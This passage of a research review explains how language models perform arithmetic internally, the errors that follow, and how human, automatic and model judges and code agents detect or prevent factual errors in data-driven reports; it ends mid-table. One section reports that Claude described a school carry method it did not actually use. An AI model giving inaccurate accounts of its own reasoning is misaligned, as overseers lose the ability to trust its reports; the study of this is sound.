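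| | Without commas | With commas |
|---|---|---|
| First number | 830 · 208 · 0 | 8 · 302 · 080 |
| Second number | 352 · 945 · 6 | 3 · 529 · 456 |
| Sum | 118 · 315 · 36 | 11 · 831 · 536 |
| GPT-3.5, correct answers | 75.6% | 97.8% |
| GPT-4, correct answers | 84.4% | 98.9% |

Without commas, the groups in this example don't line up. The sum's first group, 118, starts at the ten-millions digit, while the first groups of the two numbers being added, 830 and 352, start at the millions digit. This happens whenever two numbers of equal length have a longer sum. In a larger set of problems, GPT-3.5 got 8.25% of the sums right when the answer was longer than both numbers. Nearly all its wrong answers had the first three digits right and the fourth wrong. When the answer was as long as one of the numbers, it got about 94% right even without commas.

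Other separators, such as "#", worked about as well as commas, so commas didn't help by making the numbers look familiar. Separators that grouped digits from the left didn't help, so the extra tokens weren't the cause. The number of carries made little difference. When GPT-3.5 first rewrote the problem with commas and then answered, it did nearly as well as when the problem already had them.

### Adding 36 and 59

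In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024, adds 36 and 59.

Single neurons are hard to interpret because most respond to several unrelated things. The researchers therefore trained a substitute for the neurons, made of 30 million "features" that together imitate their output. Few features are active at once, and many respond to something a person can name, such as a number ending in 9. For a given prompt, the researchers calculated how strongly each active feature influenced later features and the answer, then drew a diagram of only the important features.

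They found two main paths from the question to the answer:

- **Size.** Features for numbers near 36 and near 60 activate a feature for sums near 92.
- **Last digit.** Features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 activate a feature for sums ending in 5.

The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. The next closest, 85, is seven away, so the estimate can be a little off without changing the answer.

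The last-digit path uses something like a memorised addition table, with a feature for the combination of 6 and 9. The model needs features for particular combinations as an intermediate step because it can't go straight from the two digits to "ends in 5". A feature only adds up its inputs and switches on when the total is high enough. Suppose a feature switched on for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. Together, these two sums have the same inputs as 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, so the feature would also switch on for at least one of those, although neither makes 5.

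The diagram describes the substitute, which only approximates Claude, so Anthropic's researchers also intervened in Claude itself. When they suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, Claude answered 98, which has the correct tens digit and the last digit of 9 + 9. But suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 produced 91, not the 92 that 6 + 6 would suggest. Suppressing the size features left the last-digit path intact, which is good evidence that the two paths are largely separate.

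The feature for 6 and 9 also responds in texts that contain no plus sign. One is a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the year of publication is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with the one for 9 and 9, Claude predicted 1998. Another is a table of monthly costs. Lindsey and colleagues describe its last cost, $35,820, as $8,970 more than the previous one, $26,880, but that sum is $35,850. The example shows that the same feature can be active when a model continues a table, whether or not the table is correct.

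When asked how it got 95, Claude described the method taught in school, saying it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. Lindsey and colleagues' explanation is that the model learns to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, but develops its internal method for adding without them. A model's account of how it calculated a figure in a report is therefore weak evidence of what it did.

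This is a detailed account of one sum in one model. The researchers found their diagrams satisfying for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published successful cases.

### Rules of thumb and clocks

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied individual neurons in four open models, mainly Llama 3 8B. They replaced a neuron's activity on one problem with its activity on another and measured how much the answer changed. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to reproduce most of the model's arithmetic.

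In the language models that Nikankin and colleagues studied, most of the neurons used for arithmetic followed simple rules. For "226 − 68", one neuron responds because the result is between 150 and 180, and it raises the probability of every answer in that range. Other rules concern whether a number is even or what remainder it leaves when divided by another number. No single rule identifies 158, but many of them each raise its probability a little. The researchers call this a "bag of heuristics". To test it, they switched off the neurons whose rules matched a problem, and accuracy fell much further than when they switched off the same number of neurons with other rules.

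The problems that Llama answered wrongly had more neurons with matching rules, on average, than those it answered correctly. But together those neurons gave slightly less support to the right answer, so the method probably failed because the rules were too weak or unreliable.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, started from the way models represent numbers. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and found that the internal state for a number a is close to

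h(a) = C · [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), …], with T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

Here C is a table of weights. The first term grows with the number, and each pair of cosine and sine terms gives a position on a circle, like the hand of a clock with T hours. Together they form a generalised helix. To add two numbers, the model would turn each hand for the first number by the amount for the second:

| Clock | 36 | 59 | Sum |
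|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 hours | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| 10 hours | 6 | 9 | 5 |
| 100 hours | 36 | 59 | 95 |

A perfect reading of the 100-hour clock would be enough to give the answer, but neighbouring numbers are only 3.6 degrees apart on it, compared with 36 degrees on the 10-hour clock. If a model read the 100-hour clock approximately and the 10-hour clock precisely, the result would resemble the two paths found in Claude, one for the sum's approximate size and one for its last digit. Kantamneni and Tegmark also tried adding GPT-J's numbers along a straight line fitted to its internal states. For sums below 100, this method was right less than 20% of the time, while GPT-J itself was right more than 80% of the time. The clocks may therefore protect the model from small inaccuracies.

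All three studies found that the model combines several partial results, and none found it using the method taught in school. The researchers disagree about whether the partial results belong to a single algorithm. Kantamneni and Tegmark interpret the neurons as parts of a "Clock" algorithm, while Nikankin and colleagues consider periodic patterns only one part of a larger collection of rules.

Some of this disagreement is about how to describe the same neurons. A neuron that responds to sums ending in 5 implements a rule of thumb and also detects a position on the 10-hour clock. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) supports combining the two accounts. It identifies 28 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B that fall into clusters, each of which calculates the sum for one period. The model uses the same neurons to add numbers and to work out which month comes six months after August.

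The Clock account does not yet explain how models perform the addition itself. Kantamneni and Tegmark found helices for the two numbers and for their sum, but could not isolate the calculation that combines the first two helices into the third. Their evidence was also weaker for Llama than for the two older models, and they suspect that Llama uses additional methods.

Finding a pattern inside a model also doesn't prove that the model uses it. In 23 × 17 = 391, for example, the final 1 follows from 3 × 7 = 21, so a pattern that seems to represent the answer's last digit may instead represent the 21. In *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026) checked for this in the same three models. Where the evidence clearly favoured one shape, it was a helix of changing radius or a torus, which refines the earlier account. But 81% of the 1,330 patterns they checked seemed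 to come from a related quantity. Only 46, which they regard as a conservative count, passed all their tests, including whether changing the pattern affected the answer. The helix still describes fairly well how the models represent numbers, but claims that a model tracks a particular carry or digit need more evidence.

### Which errors should follow?

If a model combines an estimate with a last digit, it should make two kinds of mistake. A wrong last digit would still give an answer of about the right size, such as the 98 that Claude gave under suppression. A wrong estimate would give an answer with the right last digit but the wrong tens digit. If the estimate for 36 + 59 were 89 instead of 92, the closest number ending in 5 would be 85.

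When GPT-J adds two numbers below 100, it gets the sum wrong 19.5% of the time. When the wrong answer is a number, it is exactly ten too low in 45.7% of cases and exactly ten too high in 27.9%. Checking only the last digit, a common shortcut for checking sums by hand, would miss all of these off-by-ten errors.

A missed carry would also make an answer ten too low, but Kantamneni and Tegmark found little sign that missed carries cause GPT-J's errors. Answers that were ten too low were not significantly more common when the last digits added up to more than ten. Kantamneni and Tegmark suggest that the errors arise when the model turns its internal result into a token. GPT-J's scores for the possible answers rise and fall with a period of ten, so the numbers ten above and ten below the right answer also score highly. Smaller numbers generally score higher, which would explain why the model's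 wrong answers are more often too low than too high.

### Longer numbers and borderline carries

GPT-J produces each of these answers as one token. Many newer models write one digit per token, starting from the left, so they have to compute a carry before they write the columns that produce it.

Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, studied this in Qwen3-4B, which had to add three ten-digit numbers. A smaller sum shows the difficulty. In 123 + 392 + 136, the hundreds column adds up to 5, but the right digit is 6 because of a carry. The tens column adds up to 14 and the units column to 11. Wen and colleagues define the carry potential as

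Φ = 14/10 + 11/100 = 1.51

and the carry is its whole part, 1. They propose that the model estimates Φ with some random noise and then rounds down. With δ as the fractional part of Φ and σ as the size of the noise, the chance of a wrong carry is

P(error) = Q(δ/σ) + Q((1 − δ)/σ)

where Q(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds z. The noise that best fitted Qwen's errors was about 0.05. At that level, a carry potential of 1.51 is practically safe. But if the tens column added up to 19 and the units column to 5, Φ would be 1.95, and the model would get the carry wrong about 16% of the time. The predicted curve explained 80% of the variation in the rate of off-by-one errors, which did peak near whole numbers.

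A model sometimes still holds the information needed for the right digit when it writes the wrong one. Wen and colleagues trained small programs to read the column sum and the carry potential from Qwen's internal state. They replaced a digit if adding a plausible carry to the column sum couldn't produce it. This corrected about 30% of the wrong digits and made about 2% of the right ones wrong. A further test showed that the carry was the main weakness. Supplying the true carry raised the share of correct digits from 86.7% to 96.0%, while supplying the true column sum raised it only to 90.5%.

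Larger models make similar errors on longer numbers. Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026), in *AI-rithmetic*, asked several commercial models from 2024 and 2025 to add two numbers of up to 100 digits and write only the answer. Most already made noticeable numbers of mistakes at 20 digits. Two kinds of error accounted for 88% of the mistakes by Claude Opus 4.1, 92% of those by Gemini 2.5 Pro and 63% of those by GPT-5:

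- **Borderline carries.** The model carries when a column adds up to 9, or fails to carry when it adds up to 10. Most of Claude's mistakes were of this kind.
- **Misalignment.** The model adds the numbers as if one had shifted sideways. For 555,555 + 123,456 it might begin as if adding 5,555,550 and 123,456. This was the most common mistake for Gemini and GPT-5.

GPT-5's tokenizer still groups digits in threes from the left, and the model did better when the number of digits was a multiple of three. Using single-digit tokens is not a simple fix, because the models that did so tended to make more misalignment errors overall.

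About one column in five is borderline. Bie and colleagues found that the position of the first carry error often fitted the assumption that these columns fail independently, so longer sums go wrong more often, as longer reports do. At an error rate of 2% per borderline column, a 75-digit sum with 15 such columns would be right 74% of the time. Most figures in a report have ten digits or fewer, and a ten-digit sum with two borderline columns would be right 96% of the time. They don't report whether the models reasoned in hidden text before answering, so their results aren't a clean test of internal arithmetic.

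### Products and percentages

Multiplication produces different errors because its carries can be much larger. The carry potential stays below 3 or so when adding three numbers, but can reach 17 when multiplying two two-digit numbers. *Close enough?* (2026) examined 3,542 wrong tens digits in products by the small model Qwen3.5-2B. In 92.7% of cases, the wrong digit and the correct one were both odd or both even, compared with 44.4% expected by chance. A carry that is wrong by one changes an odd digit to an even one or the reverse, so the off-by-one errors common in addition can't explain most of these mistakes.

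These studies give less guidance on percentages and averages. In the closest test, Kantamneni and Tegmark had GPT-J multiply even numbers below 100 by 1.5, which is the same as taking 150% of each. The model was right 80% of the time, about as often as for addition. But replacing its internal state for a number with the number's helix preserved only about 66% of the state's effect on the answer, compared with 86% for addition. A more general description with the same number of dimensions did better on multiplication, so the model probably uses information about the number that the helix leaves out.

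A percentage change is harder still, because it takes a subtraction and a division. An average takes a sum, a count and a division. Claude 3.5 Haiku can do at least a short chain of operations internally. For (4 + 5) × 3, Lindsey and colleagues found features that used the 9 as an intermediate result and others that marked the expression as unfinished. By default, the features for 4 + 5 would also have made the model more likely to answer 9. A model might therefore report a correct intermediate result as the final one, but Lindsey and colleagues did not measure how often this happens.

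### What written steps change

A model that writes out its steps can spread a calculation over many tokens instead of completing it all before writing one. It can write a total, read it back as input and then divide it. In a long sum, it can start with the units and write down each carry, so it does not have to estimate carries as it would when writing the answer from left to right. This fits Yu and colleagues' finding that a small model became far less accurate when it had to answer before reasoning.

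The strongest models rely less than weaker ones on written steps for ordinary arithmetic. GPT-5.5 got 98.5% of four-digit multiplications right without written reasoning, according to *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026). The error rates of GPT-J or Qwen3-4B are therefore a poor guide to how often a model like GPT-5.5 would get a simple total wrong.

Adding two cells is no harder in a long table than in a short one, but a claim about the whole table involves more items as the table grows. *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) tested GPT-5.2 on three problems of this second type, including finding the majority in a list, which is the calculation behind a statement with "most". As the problems grew, accuracy quickly fell to chance with reasoning switched off, but was nearly perfect with reasoning on, even at the lowest setting. The number of reasoning tokens grew roughly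 in proportion to problem size. Switching off reasoning to save time or money is therefore riskier for a claim about hundreds of rows than for the sum of two cells.

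## A contest to detect the errors, and model judges since

Larger models and written reasoning make errors rarer, but someone still has to find the ones that remain. Having three trained annotators check one basketball report costs about $30. That is too expensive for thousands of texts, so researchers have long used automatic scores, many of which don't measure whether a text is true.

### Why a similar text can be false

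The traditional scores compare a generated text with one that a person wrote from the same data. BLEU, the best known, measures what share of the generated text's words also occur in the human text, and does the same for sequences of two, three and four words:

BLEU = b × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^¼

Here p₁ is the share of single words that match, p₂ is the share of two-word sequences, and so on. The factor b lowers the score of texts that are shorter than the human one. Suppose a person wrote "Canada won 3 gold medals, one more than Mexico" about the medal table. Two generated sentences of the same length would get these scores, ignoring punctuation:

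| Generated sentence | p₁ | p₂ | p₃ | p₄ | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada won 2 gold medals, one more than Mexico (false) | 8/9 | 6/8 | 4/7 | 3/6 | 0.66 |
| With 3 golds, Canada finished one ahead of Mexico (true) | 4/9 | 0/8 | 0/7 | 0/6 | 0 |

A wrong digit lowers BLEU even less in a longer text. In a 300-word report that otherwise matched the human one exactly, it would lower the score from 1 to about 0.99. Thomson and colleagues advise against using such scores to measure accuracy in complex reports. The scores measure wording instead of meaning, and there are many correct ways to describe a game.

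### Comparing the text with the data

Wiseman and colleagues' method checks accuracy by extracting facts from the text and matching them to the box score, but it caught fewer than 40% of wrong names and numbers. Thomson and colleagues point out that the extraction program learned only from facts that were in the data, so it is likely to overlook hallucinations.

Dušek and Kasner (2020), in *Evaluating Semantic Accuracy of Data-to-Text Generation with Natural Language Inference*, tested whether the data entail the text. They used a classifier that takes two passages and estimates the probability that the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. They turned the data into sentences with simple templates, then used the classifier to compare data and text in both directions. In their example, the data list Blue Spice as a pub in the riverside area, and the generated text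 is "You can bring your kids to Blue Spice in the riverside area."

| Does this passage … | … entail this one? | Probability | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated text | Blue Spice is a pub. | 0.04 | Fact omitted |
| Generated text | Blue Spice is located in the riverside. | 0.97 | Fact present |
| Both facts | Generated text | 0.11 | Text adds something |

On short restaurant descriptions, the test agreed with a checking program written for them in 93% of cases. On WebNLG, the collection of small sets of facts, it agreed with human ratings in a little over 75% of cases. Dušek and Kasner looked at 100 disagreements from each dataset and decided that their test had been right in 45 of the restaurant cases and 42 of the WebNLG cases, so its real accuracy is probably higher than these agreement rates.

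The test's confidence correlated at 0.63 with the WebNLG ratings, compared with 0.59 for BLEU and 0.73 for a related score called METEOR. Similarity scores are therefore somewhat informative about short texts. But the raters also gave lower marks to accurate sentences that were badly written, so part of these correlations probably reflects fluency.

The entailment test gives a single result for whether the whole text contains added facts, and doesn't locate them. A basketball report with 20 errors would fail in the same way as a report with one. Dušek and Kasner did not test it on texts as long as these reports.

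### The 2021 contest

Thomson and Reiter organised a contest in 2021 to find methods that were cheaper than careful human checking but agreed with its results. Entries had to mark the wrong words in basketball reports and assign each error to one of the six categories. Teams could develop their methods on 60 reports that the annotators had already marked. The test used 30 new reports, ten from each of the same three neural systems. The annotators had found 622 errors in these 30 reports.

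Four teams took part. The entry from Charles University and Pompeu Fabra University (Charles-UPF), which Kasner, Mille and Dušek (2021), in *Text-in-Context*, describe, checked each sentence in three steps:

1. A rule-based program wrote about 112 true sentences about the game. They covered the box score and also conclusions from it, such as who was the second-best scorer.
2. A search program picked the 40 sentences closest in meaning to the one under test.
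3. A small language model, RoBERTa, read these together with the sentence and labelled every token as correct or as a type of error.

One sentence in their illustration is "DeMarre Carroll chipped in 14 points, five rebounds, one assist and one steal." Carroll did not play, but Patrick Patterson had 14 points, five rebounds, one assist and no steals. The smallest correction is therefore to change the name and the number of steals.

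To get more training examples, the team planted errors in human-written reports by swapping names and changing numbers slightly. In development tests with the final settings, a model trained only on planted errors found 17% of the real ones. Training it also on reports in which people had marked the errors raised this to 61%.

*Automatic Verification of Data Summaries*, by Rezgui, Saeed and Papotti, describes the entry from the French institute Eurecom, which treated the task as fact-checking. The system picked out a claim such as "18 points", worked out whose points they were and queried the game data. *Grounding NBA Matchup Summaries* (Nomoto, 2021) describes the entry from Japan's National Institute of Japanese Literature (NIJL). That system applied rules to names and other words, with different rules for the beginning, middle and end of a report. A classifier decided what each number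 referred to. Nomoto's was the only entry that also consulted the human-written report on the same game.

In *Shared Task in Evaluating Accuracy*, Garneau and Lamontagne (2021) of Laval University combined software with one human annotator. Their rules looked for each pair of a name and a number in the box score, and classifiers flagged other suspicious words from the sentence alone. The annotator then reviewed the report on a web page that showed these flags and linked to the statistics. The contest scored the software's flags both on their own and after the annotator's corrections.

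Recall is the share of real errors that an entry found, and precision is the share of its marks that were real errors. Each cell gives recall first, then precision.

| Errors | Laval, with annotator | Charles-UPF | NIJL | Laval, software only | Eurecom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 84% / 88% | 69% / 76% | 52% / 49% | 50% / 33% | 8% / 31% |
| Name | 92% / 94% | 75% / 85% | 36% / 97% | 59% / 79% | 0% / – |
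| Number | 86% / 88% | 78% / 75% | 70% / 42% | 44% / 35% | 21% / 33% |
| Word | 68% / 73% | 51% / 48% | 35% / 30% | 36% / 14% | 1% / 10% |
| Context | 75% / 40% | 0% / – | 0% / – | 0% / – | 0% / – |
| Not checkable | 24% / 39% | 0% / – | 0% / – | 50% / 19% | 0% / – |
| Other | 0% / – | 0% / – | 0% / – | 0% / – | 0% / – |

The best automatic entry, Charles-UPF, found 69% of the errors, and Laval's annotator found 84% with the help of software. No program found a context error, such as wrongly implying that Isaiah Thomas played for the Grizzlies. Charles-UPF couldn't, because it processed each sentence without the sentences around it.

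The scores for single categories are less certain than the totals. In *The Accuracy Evaluation Shared Task as a Retrospective Reproduction Study*, Thomson and Reiter found that annotators marked a consistent average number of errors per report across three separate rounds, but the counts by system and category varied more.

It isn't clear how much the software helped Laval's annotator. Single annotators in Thomson and colleagues' study found 82% to 87% of errors without it, but they knew basketball. Laval's annotator did not, and needed several reports to learn that a player who "led the bench" was the best of the substitutes. The annotator's recall was only 66% and precision 49% on the 60 development reports, which came first. The software's own scores hardly changed between the two sets, so the annotator's improvement probably came mostly from experience.

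The clearest gain was speed. The annotator spent 10 to 15 minutes on a report, compared with 20 to 30 minutes for each of the three original annotators. Garneau and Lamontagne had no time to test an annotator without the flags, which would have shown how much of the time saved was due to the software.

### The errors that every program missed

Together, the automatic entries found 538 of the 622 errors, or 86%. Combining their marks would still make a poor detector, because Laval's software alone made roughly 620 false marks. No program found the other 84 errors, which Thomson and Reiter sorted by the kind of sentence they appeared in.

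| Kind of sentence | Errors | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison of two teams | 26 | The Nets were "out-scoring the Kings 28-28" |
| "Only other" | 14 | Ben McLemore was the "only other" Net with at least ten points |
| Facts from outside the game | 11 | A player's average over earlier games |
| Group of players | 6 | A wrong statement about a duo |
| Simple statement | 27 | Buddy Hield gets Eric Gordon's 29 points |

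To check the claim about McLemore, a program has to confirm that he played for the Nets and scored at least ten points. It then has to find every other Net who scored at least ten and check that the report has already mentioned them all. This last step requires both the box score and the report's earlier sentences.

Wrong cardinal numbers, such as a player's points, were much easier to find. They made up a third of all the errors but only 8% of those that every program missed. These figures imply that about 3% of the wrong cardinal numbers were missed by every program, compared with nearly a fifth of the other errors. Thomson and Reiter expected the harder errors to become a larger share of the total as text generators stopped making simple ones.

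### Language models as judges

A general-purpose language model can check texts on a new subject without training examples or templates. It receives the data, the text and definitions of the error types, and lists each wrong passage with a reason and a category. Song and colleagues used this format in August 2026. Some researchers still prefer human checkers. Sundararajan and colleagues marked their basketball reports by hand and left a model judge for future work.

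*LLMs as Span Annotators* (Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) compared six models with people on 1,200 texts about weather, phones and football matches. Of the 230 people who took a qualifying test, 50 passed, and 45 of those did the marking.

Kasner and colleagues measured agreement with the F1 score, calculated from precision P and recall R:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

A detector needs both high precision and high recall to get a high F1, because F1 is always closer to the lower of the two. Here, a detector's marks earned partial credit when they partly overlapped the human marks. The human marks count as correct in the table.

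| Model | Reasoning model | F1, same category | F1, any category | Texts with no marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | Yes | 0.33 | 0.46 | 36% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | No | 0.30 | 0.45 | 23% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | Yes | 0.28 | 0.46 | 29% |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | Yes | 0.23 | 0.39 | 44% |
| GPT-4o | No | 0.21 | 0.35 | 5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | No | 0.18 | 0.38 | 7% |

People also disagree about which words are wrong, so these scores are less poor than they look. When seven of the researchers marked the same 12 texts, their average agreement was only 0.44. The three best models agreed with the crowdworkers about as well as the crowdworkers agreed with each other.

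The models were also far cheaper and faster. Marking 1,000 texts cost about $500 with crowdworkers, $10.50 with Claude and $3.60 with o3-mini. A crowdworker took 129 seconds per text, compared with 9 seconds for Claude and 22 for o3-mini.

Low agreement doesn't show who was wrong, so the researchers checked a sample of marks without knowing who had made them. The models differed greatly. These are the shares for the data-to-text task, calculated from the published counts:

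| Marks made by | Correct | Partly correct | Wrong category | Incorrect | Undecidable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three reasoning models (54 marks) | 61% | 17% | 13% | 4% | 6% |
| Three other models (54 marks) | 35% | 9% | 11% | 44% | 0% |
| People (108 marks) | 45% | 4% | 16% | 29% | 6% |

Only two of the reasoning models' 54 marks were plainly incorrect. The sample is small, and it included three marks from every category for each model, so rare categories are overrepresented. It also doesn't measure missed errors. Still, the gap is large enough to suggest that reasoning models raise fewer false alarms, and that the human marks were a weak standard for judging them.

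Comparing DeepSeek-R1 70B with Llama 3.3 70B is the fairest test of reasoning, because DeepSeek-R1 70B is a version of Llama with further training. Telling Llama to think step by step made it worse. In a preliminary test on 84 texts, the number of errors it marked fell from 2.4 to 0.8 per text, and its F1 score fell from 0.20 to 0.09. Llama tended to produce arguments against marking real errors and then leave those errors unmarked.

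### Errors in newspaper articles

GPT-5.4, a much newer model, did poorly on a related task. Iwamoto, Omura and Ishihara (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text*, studied 234 corrections published by the Japanese business newspaper Nikkei. Of these, 121 corrected wrong words and 79 corrected wrong numbers or units, such as "two tons" for 20,000 tons and "per barrel" for "per gallon". The researchers planted similar errors in other Nikkei articles and asked models to mark them.

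Of the words GPT-5.4 marked as errors, 78.7% were wrong (its precision), but it found 38.8% of all the wrong words (its recall). Its F1 score, the harmonic mean of the two, was 52.0%. Training on planted errors raised the scores of two models with about 8 billion parameters, one from 11% to 36% and the other from 15% to 31%.

GPT-5.4 had no source data in the Nikkei test, so the result doesn't mean that it would miss 61% of the errors in a report about a table it could see. One correction changed a company's capital from 30 million yen to 35 million. A judge with the company's accounts could check that figure, but a judge with only the article would have to know it already. The test is closer to reading a report without seeing the table.

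GPT-5.4 did best on errors that could be detected from the surrounding text. It did worse on errors that required outside knowledge, which made up most of the test. It was relatively good at detecting wrong units and misplaced digits. Iwamoto and colleagues explain that such errors often produce absurd values, such as a record human body weight of 635 grams instead of 635 kilograms.

GPT-5.4's F1 score fell to 16.9% on 147 errors that Nikkei had printed and then corrected. Iwamoto and colleagues suggest that these errors depend more on background knowledge and follow more complicated patterns. Another likely reason is that editors had removed the obvious mistakes before publication. Training on planted errors also worked badly for the Charles-UPF entry and for Yang and colleagues' critics, so planted errors seem a poor substitute for real ones in both training and testing.

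### How judges go wrong

Missed errors make a text generator look better than it is, and false alarms make it look worse. The balance between them changes as generators improve. Suppose a judge finds 80% of wrong claims and wrongly flags 2% of correct ones. For 1,000 claims, the results would be:

| | 100 claims are wrong | 10 claims are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Errors found | 80 | 8 |
| False alarms | 18 | 20 |
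| Errors reported | 98 | 28 |
| Precision | 82% | 29% |

For the weaker generator, the judge's error count is almost exactly right because missed errors and false alarms nearly cancel out. For the better one, the same judge's count is almost three times too high. A judge that was accurate enough for the models of 2024 may therefore, without changing, be too inaccurate for those of 2026.

Some judges raise far more false alarms than this. In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), GPT-4o marked 1.5 to 2.1 times as many errors as the human annotators did, often giving nonsensical reasons. Kasner and colleagues found that models flagged rounded values and claimed that wind speeds were missing when they were in the data. GPT-4o sometimes marked a passage as an error while stating that the passage agreed with the data. Detailed instructions can prevent some of these false alarms, but not those caused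 by misreading the data.

The text under review can also mislead a judge. In Yang and colleagues' study, for example, Claude Sonnet 3.7 accepted a false count of Soviet silver medals. The Charles-UPF method partly avoids this problem because it generates the true sentences by rule, without using the report. Eida and colleagues' Python checkers also calculate their verdicts from the table.

A judge might also favour text written by itself or by a similar model. There is little evidence on this for data-to-text generation. Chen, Heininger and colleagues (2025), in *Integration of LLM Quality Assurance into an NLG System*, used GPT-4 to find grammar and spelling mistakes in translated basketball reports, then used GPT-4 again to judge whether its findings were right. By this standard, its precision was 94% to 98%. No person checked the results, and a mistake that both runs missed wouldn't count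 against either.

GPT-4 rated only 31% to 62% of its own revisions as improvements, depending on the language, so it did not simply approve its own work. In German, its first run found just 55% of the ungrammatical text that its second run identified. The experiment therefore shows why a model shouldn't supply the answer key for its own test, but it doesn't measure whether a model favours its own writing. Measuring that would require models from several companies to judge the same texts, with people checking the passages on which the models disagree.

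## What code tools and the models of 2026 fix and leave

Finding errors after a model has written them is slow and unreliable, so it is better to prevent them. A model can prevent calculation errors by writing a short program and leaving the arithmetic to the computer, which doesn't have to estimate carries or totals as a language model does internally. Gao, Madaan and colleagues proposed this for word problems in *PAL: Program-aided Language Models* (2022). Their model wrote its reasoning steps as Python code, and the Python interpreter worked out the answer.

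A code agent takes the idea further, because the model sees what its program returned and can then write another one.

### From a question to a program

Suppose we give a code agent this table of invented sales figures, in thousands of dollars, and ask by what percentage sales at the open shops grew from 2024 to 2025.

| Shop | Open | Sales 2024 | Sales 2025 | Target 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | yes | 200 | 250 | 260 |
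| South | yes | 300 | 330 | 340 |
| East | no | 100 | 20 | 110 |

The agent works in four steps:

1. The software loads the table into Python under a short name, such as `df`, and shows the model the columns and some or all of the rows.
2. The model writes a program.
3. The software runs the program and returns the output.
4. The model writes its answer. If the program failed or the output looks odd, it goes back to step 2.

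A correct program could look like this:

```
shops = df[df["Open"] == "yes"]
old = shops["Sales 2024"].sum()
new = shops["Sales 2025"].sum()
print(100 * (new - old) / old)
```

The code prints 16.0, because sales at the two open shops rose from 500 to 580. The computer does only the third step. In the second, the model chooses the rows, columns and formula, and a wrong choice gives a wrong answer even if the arithmetic is correct.

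| Program | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | (580 − 500) / 500 | 16.0% |
| Divides by the new total | (580 − 500) / 580 | 13.8% |
| Leaves out the filter for open shops | (600 − 600) / 600 | 0.0% |
| Uses the target column for 2025 | (600 − 500) / 500 | 20.0% |
| Averages the two shops' growth rates | (25% + 10%) / 2 | 17.5% |

All five programs run without an error message, and most of the results look plausible. A flaw in the table can also produce a plausible but wrong result without an error message. If South's cell for 2025 is empty, pandas, the usual Python software for tables, skips it when adding up the column. The program then compares 250 with 500 and reports that sales fell by half.

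The fourth step is ordinary text generation, so the model can still copy 16.0 wrongly, or write that sales grew at every shop when the program never processed the data for East.

### Wrong numerators in database queries

The best catalogue of such wrong choices comes from databases, where a model translates a question into SQL, the standard query language. Shen, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding, Detecting, and Repairing Real-World In-Context-Learning-Based Text-to-SQL Errors*, classified 4,602 incorrect queries written by four systems. On BIRD, the harder of the study's two test sets, almost half of all queries contained an error. The study's error rates are out of date, because it first came out in January 2025 and used 2024 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o.

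Some of the errors made the query fail, for example by calling a function that the database doesn't have. Others could only be recognised by someone who knew the question. About 40% of this second group were errors in what the query returned. For example, when the question was whose post was the most popular, one query returned the post's view count instead of a name. Queries for ratios often had the wrong numerator or denominator, though Shen and colleagues don't count these cases separately.

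A database can also follow rules that the model didn't allow for. In one example, the database divided one whole number by another and dropped the remainder, giving 1 instead of 1.416. In another, a column stored speeds as text, so a query for the fastest driver ranked 91.610 above 257.320, because 9 comes after 2.

One system, MAC-SQL, ran on BIRD with both models. The table shows its error counts, and the last column gives the errors that remained after GPT-3.5 rewrote any query that had failed, returned nothing or returned missing values.

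| Error | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-3.5, after rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid syntax, or tables and columns that don't match the database | 96 | 17 | 29 |
| Wrong table | 87 | 10 | 71 |
| Wrong filter | 64 | 42 | 55 |
| Wrong output column or formula | 115 | 84 | 111 |
| All errors, including other kinds | 786 | 448 | 657 |

The better model made 82% fewer errors of the first kind, most of which stop a query from running, but only 27% fewer errors in the output column or formula. Column and formula errors therefore rose from 15% to 19% of all errors, even though there were fewer of them. Rewriting queries after a visible failure barely affected these errors, because a query with the wrong denominator runs normally and returns a number.

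GPT-3.5 repaired more queries when told to rewrite all of them, including those that had run normally, than when it rewrote only those with visible problems. But it also broke 47 to 55 correct queries, instead of 4.

### Tables with flaws in them

In *Understanding Errors in LLM-Based Question Answering over Imperfect Tables*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested code agents on data that contained mistakes, as real data often do. Their 313 questions came from RADAR, a 2025 test set. Examples include finding the average hourly pay of nurses across US states and counting the board games that suit a certain number of players. Some tables are clean, and each of the others has one of five kinds of flaw.

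| Flaw | Example |
|---|---|
| Missing value | An empty cell |
| Bad value | A placeholder such as −1, 9999 or "TEST" |
| Outlier | A breathing rate of 220 per minute |
| Inconsistent format | "22 lbs" in one row and "22 pounds" in another |
| Contradiction | An end time before the start time |

The right answer is the one a careful analyst would get after dealing with the flaw. If the analyst can work out the correct value from the rest of the table, such as a missing duration from the start and end times, they restore it. Otherwise, they leave out the row.

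Each model answered in two ways. In direct mode, it read the table and replied once. As a code agent, it could also run Python over several turns. The agent's instructions listed the five kinds of flaw and asked it to correct each flaw or discard the row.

These are the percentages of right answers on all 313 questions:

| Model | Direct | Code agent |
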